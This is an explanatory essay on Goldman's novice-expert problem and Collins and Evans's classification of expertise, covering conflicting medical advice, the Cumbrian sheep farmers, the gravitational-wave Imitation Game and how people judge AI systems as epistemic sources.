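# Interactional and Referred Expertise: Judging Sources That Know More Than You Do

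## The problem of judging someone who knows more than you

Interactional expertise is fluency in the spoken language of a specialist field without the ability to do the field's work. Referred expertise is experience of working in one specialism, used to judge or manage work in another. Both terms come from a classification of expertise by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. Either kind might let a person judge specialists whose work he or she cannot do. People with neither kind still have to judge doctors, mechanics, expert witnesses and now AI systems.

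A man with early prostate cancer may hear a urologist recommend surgery and a radiation oncologist recommend radiation. Each doctor is recommending the treatment they provide, for reasons the man can't check. In *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations*, Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues (2023) coded recordings of 108 patients at an American university hospital who each saw both kinds of doctor. The recommendations matched exactly for only 33 patients. For 14, the urologist recommended surgery alone and the radiation oncologist recommended radiation alone. In a milder and more common mismatch, the radiation oncologist called the two treatments equally suitable. The patient's age and tumour grade had no significant bearing on whether his doctors agreed.

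Either treatment may have been right for many of these men, since ten-year survival is about the same under both and the choice depends partly on what a patient values. But Delaney and colleagues also cite a survey in which most urologists believed that surgery gave better survival. Some of the disagreement is therefore about facts, and a patient cannot tell whether he is hearing a disagreement about facts or about values.

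Patients who doubt a doctor's advice usually see a second doctor, but this can create more doubt if the two disagree. Since December 2018, Germany has given patients with statutory insurance the right to a free second opinion before certain operations. *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* (May, Bruch and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 22 specialists about the scheme. One ear, nose and throat doctor said that when opinions differ, "in the end, the patient cannot judge who is right".

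### Goldman's novice-expert problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its modern form in *Experts* (2001), where a novice must decide which of two people to believe when both pass for experts and their claims are incompatible. The decision is hard because he has to make it while remaining a novice. He lacks the time, money or ability to train in the field, and he has no opinions of his own there, or none that he trusts enough to use. He therefore can't compare the experts' answers with his own, as a physicist can when she doubts another physicist.

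In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates already asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. More recently, the philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman finds this too pessimistic, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones.

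He lists five possible sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by people competent to judge them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes through the same list and argues that, in a live dispute, novices would need the expertise they lack to use any item on it well.

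### What the evidence is worth to a novice

The experts' arguments are probably the least promising evidence for a novice, though they are the obvious place to start. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot establish whether they are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. He can still notice how a debate goes, and if one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Levy replies that well-prepared debaters will outperform genuine experts who debate badly, and that industry advocates come well prepared on subjects such as climate change. The prostate patient has no debate to watch, since he meets his doctors one at a time.

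Agreement among experts counts for more, provided that they reached their views with some independence. Goldman shows why with a little probability theory. How far one expert's belief should move you depends on a ratio: how likely she would be to believe the claim if it were true, divided by how likely she would be to believe it if it were false. Suppose those figures are 80% and 20%. Her word then multiplies the odds by four, and a claim that you thought as likely as not becomes 80% likely. A second expert, equally good, who worked the matter out separately multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But suppose that the second expert merely follows the first, and is as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right. His ratio is one, and you are still at 80%. A hundred such followers would leave you there too. In symbols, when an expert X already believes a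 hypothesis H, the agreement of another expert Y adds weight only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Doctors who give second opinions may not always be as independent as this requires. Jahanzeb (2026), in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, reviewed sixty publications, including interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists, who avoided reporting minor disagreements with the first doctor to protect the working relationship. A second doctor's "I agree with your surgeon" is therefore a bit weaker as evidence than the patient thinks. Levy adds that scientists rely on one another all the time and are usually right to, so a novice would have to know how much reliance is healthy in the particular field, which is itself specialist knowledge.

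An expert's interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If only one of two experts stands to gain from what she says, a novice who knows nothing else should trust the other more. This doesn't help the prostate patient, because both of his doctors tend to favour the treatment their own specialty provides.

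People may not discount an expert's advice for bias even when they could. University of Utah Health's *When doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (2016) describes a study of 219 men with prostate cancer at four American veterans' hospitals. Of the 35 whose surgeons admitted a bias towards operating, 25 had surgery, compared with 47 of the other 184. The surgeons who admitted a bias may have differed from the rest in other ways, but there is no sign in these figures that patients discounted the advice because of it.

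Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best resource. Novices can sometimes check an expert's claim later, even if they couldn't judge it when it was made. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but people there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have some method, whatever it is. Novices can also judge a repair, for example by checking whether the air conditioning works again.

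Levy's example of a car mechanic shows the limits of judging experts by their results. If your new brake pads work well, that is evidence that your mechanic can fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a man who is healthy some years after his prostate operation cannot see how he would have fared with radiation.

### Passing the question to an appraiser

Most people fall back on appraisals by others. A patient asks his family doctor which specialist to believe, or looks up where each one trained. Goldman counts credentials as appraisals too, because a degree or licence records that established members of a field once examined the holder and were satisfied.

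But the family doctor is neither a urologist nor a radiation oncologist. The patient, who wanted to know which specialist to believe, now has to judge whether his family doctor can tell a good specialist from a bad one, and he is hardly better placed to do that. If he asks somebody else about the family doctor, he has to judge that person too. Levy says that appraisal of this kind "risks pushing the question up a level", and that people who disagree about which experts to trust are unlikely to agree on the appraisers either. For example, those who sow doubt about climate science have set up their own institutions, which award their own prizes.

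Goldman has a partial answer. The series can stop at an expert whose track record the novice has checked himself, and the novice can then extend some trust to the people that expert trained or vouches for. Levy doubts that this helps in the cases where people most need it. In a persistent dispute, the track record is usually one of the things in dispute, and if it were easy to assess, the dispute would be over. On his view, people use Goldman's evidence only to extend trust they already have to new people, and those who start by trusting the wrong people will extend their misplaced trust just as easily.

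Levy's examples come largely from public controversies, some involving organised efforts to obscure the facts. A patient choosing between surgeons, or a hospital choosing a laboratory, seldom faces anything like that, and Goldman's modest optimism seems about right there. In every case, though, someone else's verdict on an expert is only as good as that person's ability to judge experts, and the novice needs some reason to believe in that ability.

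### Tacit knowledge

We can't avoid this problem by having each doctor write out the complete case for her advice and giving both documents to a clever, neutral reader. One obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people have and use but cannot fully put into words. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. People usually gain such knowledge by taking part in a practice. A baker, for example, knows from the feel of the dough when to stop kneading. She can tell an apprentice to stop when it is smooth and springy, but he has to handle many batches before those words mean to him what they mean to her.

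A surgeon's sense that a particular patient would come through an operation well may be of the same kind. If so, her written argument leaves out some of the basis for her judgment, and a reader who has checked every line of it has still not checked the judgment. But a habit or a prejudice can feel the same to her, and she might say "in my experience" in either case. To tell the difference, an outsider has to look at how her patients do or ask someone who has worked with her.

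### The claim and the source

Levy notes two ways to decide whom to believe. You can try to settle the issue yourself, or you can try to judge how reliable the people testifying about it are. It helps to separate the question of whether a claim is right from the question of whether its source (a person, an institution or an AI system) is reliable, because reliable sources are sometimes wrong and cranks are occasionally right.

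Most people faced with conflicting experts go straight to the second question and judge the source rather than the medical claim. In interviews for *How socioeconomically disadvantaged people access, understand, appraise, and apply health information*, people who had heard conflicting advice from different professionals tended to side with the doctor they already knew. One would always choose their family doctor of 14 years, who had their entire record.

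You need knowledge of the subject to judge a claim directly, but you can sometimes judge a source with knowledge of the source alone. In an example from Goldman, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. It seems reasonable to believe him. Then you open your eyes and find that he is wearing a blindfold and facing away from the road. You have learned nothing about the cars, but you now have excellent reason to ignore what he told you about them.

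With AI systems, knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the source often belong to different people. A mathematician can check an AI system's proof line by line without knowing which company built the system or how. An engineer may know how the developers trained it and on what sorts of problem it tends to fail, yet be unable to follow the proof. He can estimate the odds that a proof from this system is sound, but he cannot tell whether a particular line is. Each can also help the other. A mathematician who has checked fifty of the system's proofs has learned a good deal about the source, and an engineer who knows that the system glosses over steps when it gets stuck can tell her where to look first.

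### Why AI makes the problem pressing

According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026), many people now treat generative AI as an epistemic authority, meaning a source better placed to know than they are. They use it for tasks as different as rewording emails, summarising patient consultations and assessing job applications. The paper ties legitimate authority to a sufficient understanding of what the technology can and cannot do. This is knowledge about the source, and few people who defer to a chatbot have much of it.

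Believing that a source is an authority does not make it one. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) uses a definition under which an authority must really be in a substantially better position to know than the person who relies on it. Authority in this sense is relative, so a system might be an authority for a patient but not for his doctor.

Doctors now sometimes face this problem too. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a study of a Microsoft system that works through a medical case step by step, asking for information and ordering tests. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of a set of complex cases, according to *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The cases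 were simulations, so the study could not show how patients would fare.

A patient would ordinarily ask a general physician whether to believe a surprising diagnosis, but on cases like these the physician knows less than the source she would have to judge. She can still help judge the diagnosis. Levy allows that deciding between answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, and a physician who would never have thought of a rare disease can often order the test that confirms it. If there is no such test, she has to decide how far to trust the system, and her medical training will not have taught her much about that.

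## Collins and Evans's classification of expertise

Goldman's novice has to decide which of two experts to believe. Collins and Evans were concerned with who should have a say when a country has to make a technical decision, such as whether people should eat British beef or whether to prefer nuclear power to coal. Scientists once had the last word on these decisions, because people thought they had special access to the truth. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Evans asked why anyone should give special weight to scientists' advice if it is no longer clear that scientists have this access. They answered that scientists have expertise, a skill that comes from long experience among other specialists, and that some people with no scientific qualifications have it too. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they sorted the kinds of expertise into what they called a periodic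 table.

### Why they wanted a classification

The "waves" are periods in the social study of science, which Collins and Evans admit they describe only roughly. In the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists mostly tried to explain the success of science, and they assumed that technical decisions should come from the top down. From the early 1970s, sociologists, including Collins, studied how scientists settle their disputes. They found that experiments and theories are never quite enough, and that scientists also rely on social judgements, such as whose work to trust. This second wave made scientific reasoning look more like everybody else's, which gave outsiders a stronger claim to be heard.

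The case for letting people other than certified scientists contribute to technical decisions gave no reason to set a limit on who should be included. Collins and Evans call the question of where to set that limit the Problem of Extension. Collins had a practical case in mind, the scare over MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. In Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions*, he said that "there never was a controversy" and that social scientists had represented the worried parents very well but had not thought about the supposed controversy as a piece of science.

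Collins and Evans wanted a way to identify experts before a scientific dispute is settled, because a health minister, for example, has to decide about a vaccine while scientists are still arguing. Some of their colleagues objected that nobody can tell who the experts are until the dispute is over and it is clear whose claims won, though that may be soon enough for a historian.

### The table

The order below follows *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on the book.

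| Kind | What the person has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous expertise | Skills that nearly everyone picks up by living in a society | Speaking your native language |
| Beer-mat knowledge | Isolated facts | Knowing how a bishop moves in chess |
| Popular understanding | A grasp of a field's ideas from popular books and journalism | Following a magazine article about black holes |
| Primary source knowledge | Knowledge from the field's own technical papers | A patient who reads journal articles about her illness |
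| Interactional expertise | Fluency in the field's spoken language, without the ability to do the work | A sociologist who can discuss gravitational waves with physicists |
| Contributory expertise | The ability to do the work and add to it | A physicist who helps to detect the waves |
| Ubiquitous discrimination | Everyday judgement of people | Choosing between politicians |
| Local discrimination | Knowledge of particular people or institutions | Neighbours of a nuclear plant who remember when its managers were less than open |
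| Technical connoisseurship | An eye for the results of work that one cannot do | An architect who can judge tiling but has never laid a tile |
| Downward discrimination | More knowledge than the person one is judging | A chess club player who can tell that a beginner is bluffing |
| Referred expertise | Experience of one specialism, used in another | A physicist who runs a telescope project |
| Meta-criteria | No special ability, only outward signs to go by | Checking a surgeon's credentials, track record and experience |

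The table also includes two dispositions, interactive ability, which good interviewers have in plenty, and reflective ability. Both help a person turn contact with specialists into fluency.

Some of the boundaries are rough. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) admit in *Expertise revisited II* that they still cannot say where interactional expertise ends and contributory expertise begins in a field such as literary criticism, where the work consists mostly of talking about the subject. They find this irritating but harmless, because the distinction is clear enough in the cases they care about.

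### What reading leaves out

Collins and Evans rank five kinds of specialist knowledge, from beer-mat knowledge up to contributory expertise. You can acquire the first three just by reading. Beer-mat knowledge, which Physics World's *Spot the physicist* associates with pub quizzes, doesn't enable you to do anything else, since someone who knows only how the bishop moves can't play chess. Popular understanding goes deeper, but it is reliable only where the science is settled. Journalists and textbook writers have to simplify, so their readers are often surer of a result than the specialists who are still arguing about it. Primary source knowledge, which comes from reading technical papers, can feel a lot like expertise because the papers are hard and most people never read them.

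According to Collins and Evans, you can't get from the third rung to the fourth by reading alone. The top two rungs depend on specialists' tacit knowledge, so you have to spend time with them. Collins came across this gap early in his career, when he studied scientists trying to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. Most of their lasers didn't work. He recalls in AEI's *Science as craftwork with integrity* that it mattered whether the scientists had spent time with people who had already succeeded.

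Someone who only reads the papers also misses what specialists know about one another. Collins and colleagues list some of the grounds on which gravitational-wave physicists judge a colleague's results, including having worked with him before, his reputation for running a huge laboratory, his past failures and "inside information". Little of this appears in print. Some of the grounds, such as nationality, are poor ones, but a physicist who has shared a laboratory with somebody knows things about his results that an outsider cannot look up.

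Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, read some scientific papers on the toxicity of AZT, a drug that makes a mother with HIV less likely to pass the virus to her baby. He then barred the public health service from using it for that purpose. Most researchers accepted that the drug worked, and only a few mavericks thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Martin Weinel, in an abstract among Cardiff University's *Publications*, classes Mbeki's knowledge as primary source knowledge and writes that his intervention had tragic consequences for tens of thousands of babies. Anyone who spent time among HIV researchers then would have known how few of them took the mavericks' papers seriously.

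The case is good evidence that reading can mislead, but it doesn't show that reading always does. Mbeki could also have read the clinical evidence supporting the drug, and a president who distrusted the researchers might have ignored them even after spending years with them.

### Judging experts, and the outward signs

Collins and Evans call the ability to judge experts meta-expertise. Two kinds of it, ubiquitous and local discrimination, need no knowledge of the subject, because the person turns a judgement about people into a judgement about a claim. A journalist who finds out that a tobacco company pays a group of scientists can discount what they publish without knowing anything about lungs. In Collins and Evans's own example, people who follow the news know that scientists tested cold fusion and rejected it. Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the field and knew far more about it than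 these people, went on believing in it.

The other meta-expertises require some understanding of the work itself. Collins and colleagues mention a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers to develop them. Very little science is enough to see the mistake and safely judge the protester, but it would not help you choose between two plant geneticists.

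People without any of these abilities rely on the meta-criteria: credentials, track record and experience. Credentials exclude anyone who learned the work without taking the examinations. Newcomers to a debate have no track record, and in a new field nobody has one. Collins and Evans think experience, meaning time spent doing relevant work, is the best of the three because it includes experts without certificates, but it does not guarantee competence. They point out that a man with decades of experience of lying in bed in the morning is not an expert at it, since anyone could do it as well on the first day.

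An experienced astrologer is a harder case, because he has a skill that other people lack. Collins and Evans would still keep him out of technical decisions, arguing that astrology doesn't connect with the knowledge of the relevant scientists. They concede that they have almost nothing more to say about which fields should count. This is quite a large gap, since arguments about experts are often about which fields count.

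Experience also separates specialists from other scientists. Perhaps a dozen people, whom Collins and Evans call the core-set, do experiments and develop theories that bear directly on a disputed question. They have no formal qualifications that other scientists lack. Collins and Evans infer that scientists speaking outside their specialism have nothing special to offer and should count as ordinary citizens. That seems too strong, even by the standards of their own table. A chemist would notice some blunders in a biology paper that most citizens would miss, an ability listed in the table as downward discrimination.

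### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the fells of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the government imposed restrictions that badly affected sheep farming there. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied the dealings between the farmers and the government's scientists. He found that the farmers knew a great deal about how sheep live on the fells and how rainwater behaves there, which was relevant to limiting the contamination. The scientists were reluctant to take their advice.

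Collins and Evans draw a narrower conclusion from this case than other writers, who had used it to show that ordinary people have scientific expertise. They think Cumbria had two small groups of specialists, the scientists and the farmers, and only the scientists had certificates. The farmers had contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded the scientists', but a shopkeeper in the nearest town had none. Collins and Evans therefore reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms.

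Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to separate the farmers' expertise from their rights. Suppose that, just before the accident, some London financiers had bought all the farms as a weekend resort and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would own the sheep and have a right to be heard about what happened to them, but would know nothing about sheep. The farmers would have lost much of their stake, but the scientists would have had just as much reason to consult them.

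Collins and Evans add that the farmers had long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland, because the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant had stood nearby since soon after the Second World War. This part of the case is weaker, because farmers can see where their sheep graze and where water collects, but they can't see radioactivity in the grass. Living near the plant for decades would not by itself teach them about it.

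The farmers had little influence partly because they did not speak the scientists' language. According to Collins and Evans, two groups can combine their knowledge even if only one has interactional expertise in the other's field, so the scientists could have learned enough about hill farming to use what the farmers told them. Otherwise, someone fluent in the science, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself, could have spoken for the farmers. AIDS activists in San Francisco learned the language of the relevant science themselves, and researchers then let them into discussions about how to test treatments.

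In other cases, the theory supports less public involvement. In July 1984, Britain's electricity generating board crashed a speeding train into a flask of the type it used to carry spent nuclear fuel, while the public watched on television. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said of the viewers, "If they're not convinced by this they won't be convinced by anything." Other experts noticed two details that few viewers could have known were important. The test had no rails beyond the point of impact, which might have pierced the flask, and no wheels on the wagon under it, which might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse.

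That December, an American test misled people in the opposite direction. NASA and the aviation authorities crashed an airliner to test a fuel meant to reduce fires. The aircraft burned, and newspapers declared the fuel a failure, although specialists thought the fire much less severe than it looked. Collins and Evans would have left the interpretation of both tests to experts, including those from environmental and safety groups. They also remark that viewers seemed to find the chairman unconvincing, which would mean the public judged him better than they judged the test.

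### Who decides what the question is?

In 2003, *Social Studies of Science*, which had published the paper, ran a set of comments on it, including one by Wynne, whose study had supplied the main example. In *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, Wynne (2003) argues that negotiating what a public issue is about is open in principle to every democratic citizen. Critics took him to mean that every citizen is also qualified to judge the technical questions. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, Wynne (2008) flatly denies this and says he has never believed that the public knows better than scientists.

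He objects that Collins and Evans ask who has the expertise to answer a question when people are often arguing about which question to ask. Governments tend to treat a dispute about nuclear power or genetically modified crops as a dispute about risk, so anyone who disagrees with the risk experts appears ignorant of the science. But a person can accept every figure in a risk assessment and still object to a technology, perhaps because she distrusts the institutions in charge of it or thinks scientists exaggerate how much they can predict and control.

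Wynne gives a clear example in the interview *Strife of Brian* (Antonsen and Nilsen, 2013). The European Food Safety Authority compares genetically modified crops with ordinary intensive farming, so it can find them no more harmful than the crops they replace. Compared with more ecological farming, the same crops might look needlessly damaging. Even if the Authority's scientists get every measurement right, the comparison builds in a choice about what sort of farming Europe should have.

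Collins and Evans responded the same year in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003). In later work, Collins and colleagues answered this point in detail by distinguishing political framing, or deciding what the problem is, from technical formulation, or deciding what kinds of expertise bear on it. They assign framing to citizens and politicians and formulation to experts. In Cumbria, the government's scientists had formulated the problem in terms of the half-lives of isotopes and their behaviour in soil and vegetation. They should have treated it as a problem about sheep farming on radioactive pasture, which would have brought in the farmers. Collins and colleagues count this as a technical mistake, assuming that nobody had political reasons for wanting the sheep to stay radioactive.

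They also leave the final decision to politics. A government may ignore expert advice, so long as it doesn't misrepresent what the experts think or how far they agree. Campaigners should not present a political aim as a technical finding. In the dispute over whether to sink the Brent Spar oil rig at sea, all sides eventually agreed that sinking it would have done less ecological harm than breaking it up on land. Keeping the sea pure is still a legitimate reason to oppose sinking it, but measurements of pollution can't support or refute that aim.

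Despite the tone of their exchange, both sides want politicians to stop passing off their own choices as science. Wynne would have the chair of an expert panel point out such choices, so that policy-makers have to defend them in public. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can reliably separate the political part of a decision from the technical part. Wynne thinks each shapes the other from the start. The choice of what to compare a crop with supports him, because it looks like a technical detail and sits deep inside a risk assessment. For technical formulation, Collins and colleagues would rely on specialists, along with social scientists who understand how science works, a group they nickname "The Owls". This is unlikely to reassure Wynne, because experts would be deciding where the authority of experts ends.

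### A skill or a status?

Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard also commented on the paper in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). Collins and Evans treat expertise as something a person has, whereas Jasanoff's work draws attention to the institutions that make someone an expert. In an interview with Social Science Bites (2022), she described an expert as "a particular kind of person who is qualified in particular ways", and added that a qualification also marks out what its holder does not know. A review of the 2007 book in American Scientist makes the similar point that organisations and institutions have their own ways of testing and judging who is an expert, and that the table largely omits them.

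Collins and Evans can accept much of this as a description. But the case of the sheep farmers is interesting only because they had the skill without the status. If expertise were only status, nobody could say that the scientists were wrong to ignore them. Collins and Evans also appeal to their own experience. Sociologists who study physicists work hard to learn enough physics to study them properly, and sometimes fail, so they do not behave as though expertise were just a matter of what other people call them.

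Jasanoff's emphasis matters more when an outsider has to find out who has the skill, because the outsider relies on credentials, and institutions decide who gets them.

The reviewer in American Scientist also thinks that the scheme makes sense when one specialty is plainly the relevant one, but works less well when several compete, as they do for the man with prostate cancer. His urologist and his radiation oncologist both have contributory expertise, the highest level in Collins and Evans's table. Collins and Evans acknowledge that real experts disagree, and they treat this as a separate matter from who the experts are. The man can use their table to see that both doctors deserve a hearing, but not to decide which of them to believe. For that he might want someone who understands both specialties and offers neither treatment.

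## Interactional expertise: learning the language without doing the work

Someone who understood both surgery and radiation but offered neither would have had to learn two fields without practising either. Collins and Evans think people can do this by talking with specialists for long enough. Their main example is Collins himself, who spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as two black holes merging.

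### How Collins learned to talk physics

Collins first met gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, as a doctoral student studying a dispute over whether one of them, Joseph Weber, had detected the waves. As Collins (2016) recalls in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, he went from laboratory to laboratory, conducting eight interviews that year and another 14 in 1975 and 1976. That was enough for him to write a well-known paper about the dispute, but he became fluent in the physicists' language much later. From the mid-1990s, he spent a decade attending nearly every conference and workshop they held. He saw more of them than of his fellow sociologists and talked with them about gravitational waves over coffee, lunch and dinner.

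By the end of the 1990s he was having the sort of technical conversations that the physicists had with one another. He still couldn't do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper.

In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, which was building detectors with arms four kilometres long. Each detector sends laser light along two arms and compares their lengths, because a passing wave typically stretches one and shortens the other. Drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins said Barish didn't know enough about the noise that might drown out the signal. The team had studied it only in a prototype with 40-metre arms. Barish replied that the prototype's noise was already about as low as LIGO needed, and that arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity.

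*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) includes part of the transcript, with Collins's notes for readers. At this point he challenges readers to work out what he said next. If they can't, he tells them, they have less interactional expertise than he has, however well they think they have followed his book. He asked whether the prototype used power recycling, which builds up the laser light inside the instrument. It didn't, but the big detectors would have to, because they needed more light. Collins then asked whether the new arrangement might bring noise of its own. "Of course," said Barish, but he called this technical noise, which was boring and took hard work to remove. He was ruling out unknown noise of a more fundamental kind.

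Collins noticed that Barish's argument left something out, and he knew which question would expose the gap, all without doing physics in the usual sense. A reader who had understood every word of the argument might easily have thought it unanswerable.

Collins and Evans explain this with what they now call the separation principle. A language of tennis can exist only if some people play tennis, but one person can learn it from the players without ever holding a racket. He learns more than vocabulary, because specialists' talk carries a good deal of their tacit knowledge, such as which difficulties they worry about and which they treat as routine. He doesn't learn to play, and his knowledge becomes outdated if he stops talking with players.

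The strong interactional hypothesis, as Collins and Evans call it, is that someone who has learned a field only through conversation could do as well as a practitioner in any test conducted in words. They admit this is hard to prove or disprove. Someone who fails may not have had enough conversation, and someone who passes may have learned something by watching or doing.

### The Imitation Game

Collins and Evans look for fluency with a version of the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which hidden men and women pretended to be each other. A judge who belongs to the group in question sends written questions to two hidden people. One is a real member, who answers naturally, and the other is a pretender, who answers as a member might. The judge then says which is which, or other members read the answers and give their verdicts. The researchers sum up the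 verdicts in an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right verdicts − wrong verdicts) ÷ all verdicts

Undecided judges count only in the total. A ratio of 1 means every judge spotted the pretender, and a ratio near 0 means the judges did about as well as they would have by guessing. A negative ratio means more judges chose wrongly than correctly.

For the first gravitational-wave game, a physicist in the field set seven questions by email, and another physicist in the field and Collins answered them. In one question, the physicist described a hypothetical theory in which a wave makes a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular, and asked whether a laser detector could measure this. One respondent said yes, if you added the changes in the detector's two arms instead of taking the difference. The other said it depended on the direction of the source, because waves from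 some directions would produce no signal.

Nine more physicists in the field read the answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't decide and two picked him as the physicist, which gives a ratio of (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or about −0.22. If each judge had even a 30% chance of identifying him, all nine would fail only about 4% of the time. So these physicists were probably poor at recognising Collins from these answers. But they all read the same seven pairs of answers, and they might have identified him from his answers to seven other questions.

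The rules also helped Collins. They excluded mathematics and personal questions, such as who had supervised the respondent's doctorate, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. These restrictions were fair for testing whether someone can learn a field's language without working in it, but they meant the game didn't test most of what Collins couldn't do.

One sociologist also can't tell us much about people in general, and the reviewer in *American Scientist* calls Collins the prototype of the interactional expert. But the game also works with groups. In *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and Hall tried it with colour-blind people and with people who have perfect pitch, who can name a note just by hearing it. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colour, whereas most people with normal colour vision seldom hear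 what colour blindness is like. If immersion in talk produces fluency, colour-blind people should be better at passing for colour-seeing people than the other way round. People with perfect pitch should likewise be better at passing for people without it, because they have spent their lives among them.

Collins and Evans later ran the game with blind people. Slides for a talk by Collins, from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, give these identification ratios:

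| | Pretenders immersed in the other group's talk | Pretenders with little such immersion |
|---|---|---|
| Colour vision | Colour-blind people posing as colour-seeing: 0.05 | Colour-seeing people posing as colour-blind: 0.33 |
| Pitch | People with perfect pitch posing as people without it: 0.00 | People without perfect pitch posing as people with it: 0.73 |
| Sight | Blind people posing as sighted: 0.13 | Sighted people posing as blind: 0.86 |

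When sighted people posed as blind, for example, there were 12 more right verdicts than wrong ones out of 14, a ratio of 0.86. When blind people posed as sighted, there were only 7 more out of 56, a ratio of 0.13. All three comparisons match the theory's predictions. Men and women, who spend a lot of time together, produced much closer ratios, 0.16 and 0.10, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

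In one of the games, a sighted judge asked about Hawk-Eye, the camera system that decides whether a tennis ball was out. A blind man posing as sighted said it was accurate to a few millimetres, that players often misjudge the ball because they aren't in line with the court markings, and that the system didn't really alter viewing. Four other judges read the exchange. One couldn't believe a sighted person would make the comment about viewing, and another thought the blind man gave himself away when he discussed how people judge the flight of a ball. But the other two suspected the sighted respondent, who seemed to know less about Hawk-Eye.

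### How much depends on the judge?

Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins who had worked on the early games, later turned against the theory. In *The Value of Practice* (2016), he and Lima argued that the game tests the judge at least as much as the pretender. Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly imagine them reading traffic lights by the lamp's position, so they can ask a question that exploits this mistake. Judges with normal colour vision are much less likely to think of an equally good question. Colour-blind pretenders may therefore do well partly because they get easier questions.

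Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept that judges affect the result, but point out that colour-blind judges learned about the traffic-light mistake by talking with colour-seeing people, which is itself interactional expertise. They add that a pretender still has to produce plausible answers, even to easy questions. They are right on these points, but the two halves of each experiment have different pretenders and different judges, so we can't work out from the gap between the ratios how much the pretenders and the judges each contribute. Measuring that would require giving pretenders with different amounts of immersion the same questions and judges.

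Collins's second gravitational-wave game, in 2015, comes close to this. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, set eight new questions. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several sets of markers scored each anonymous answer from one to four, for a maximum total of 32.

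| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

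The specialists gave Collins nearly as many marks as they gave one another, and they put the astronomers well behind him, although the astronomers knew far more physics. The highest-scoring astronomer wrote that he had relied on seminars, papers he had seen as a committee member and reviewer, and semi-popular articles. This result is better evidence for immersion than the first game, because everyone faced the same questions. But it still compares one very committed sociologist with three astronomers who had no particular reason to learn the subject.

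### Does understanding need a body, or practice?

The theory grew out of an argument about computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that a computer could never have human-like intelligence without a body to move around in and experience the world. The AI researcher Doug Lenat answered him with the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had written about. She was blind and had been almost totally disabled from birth, but her speech was completely fluent.

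Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies, but still thought that computers couldn't be intelligent, because they couldn't grow up in a society. He explained Madeleine's fluency by distinguishing between a group and one of its members. Wittgenstein said that if a lion could talk, we wouldn't understand it. Collins thinks this is because the lion would live mostly among other lions. A society of lions would have no use for our word "chair", because lions' knees don't bend as ours do. But a lion cub able to talk and brought up among people could learn what a chair is without ever sitting on one.

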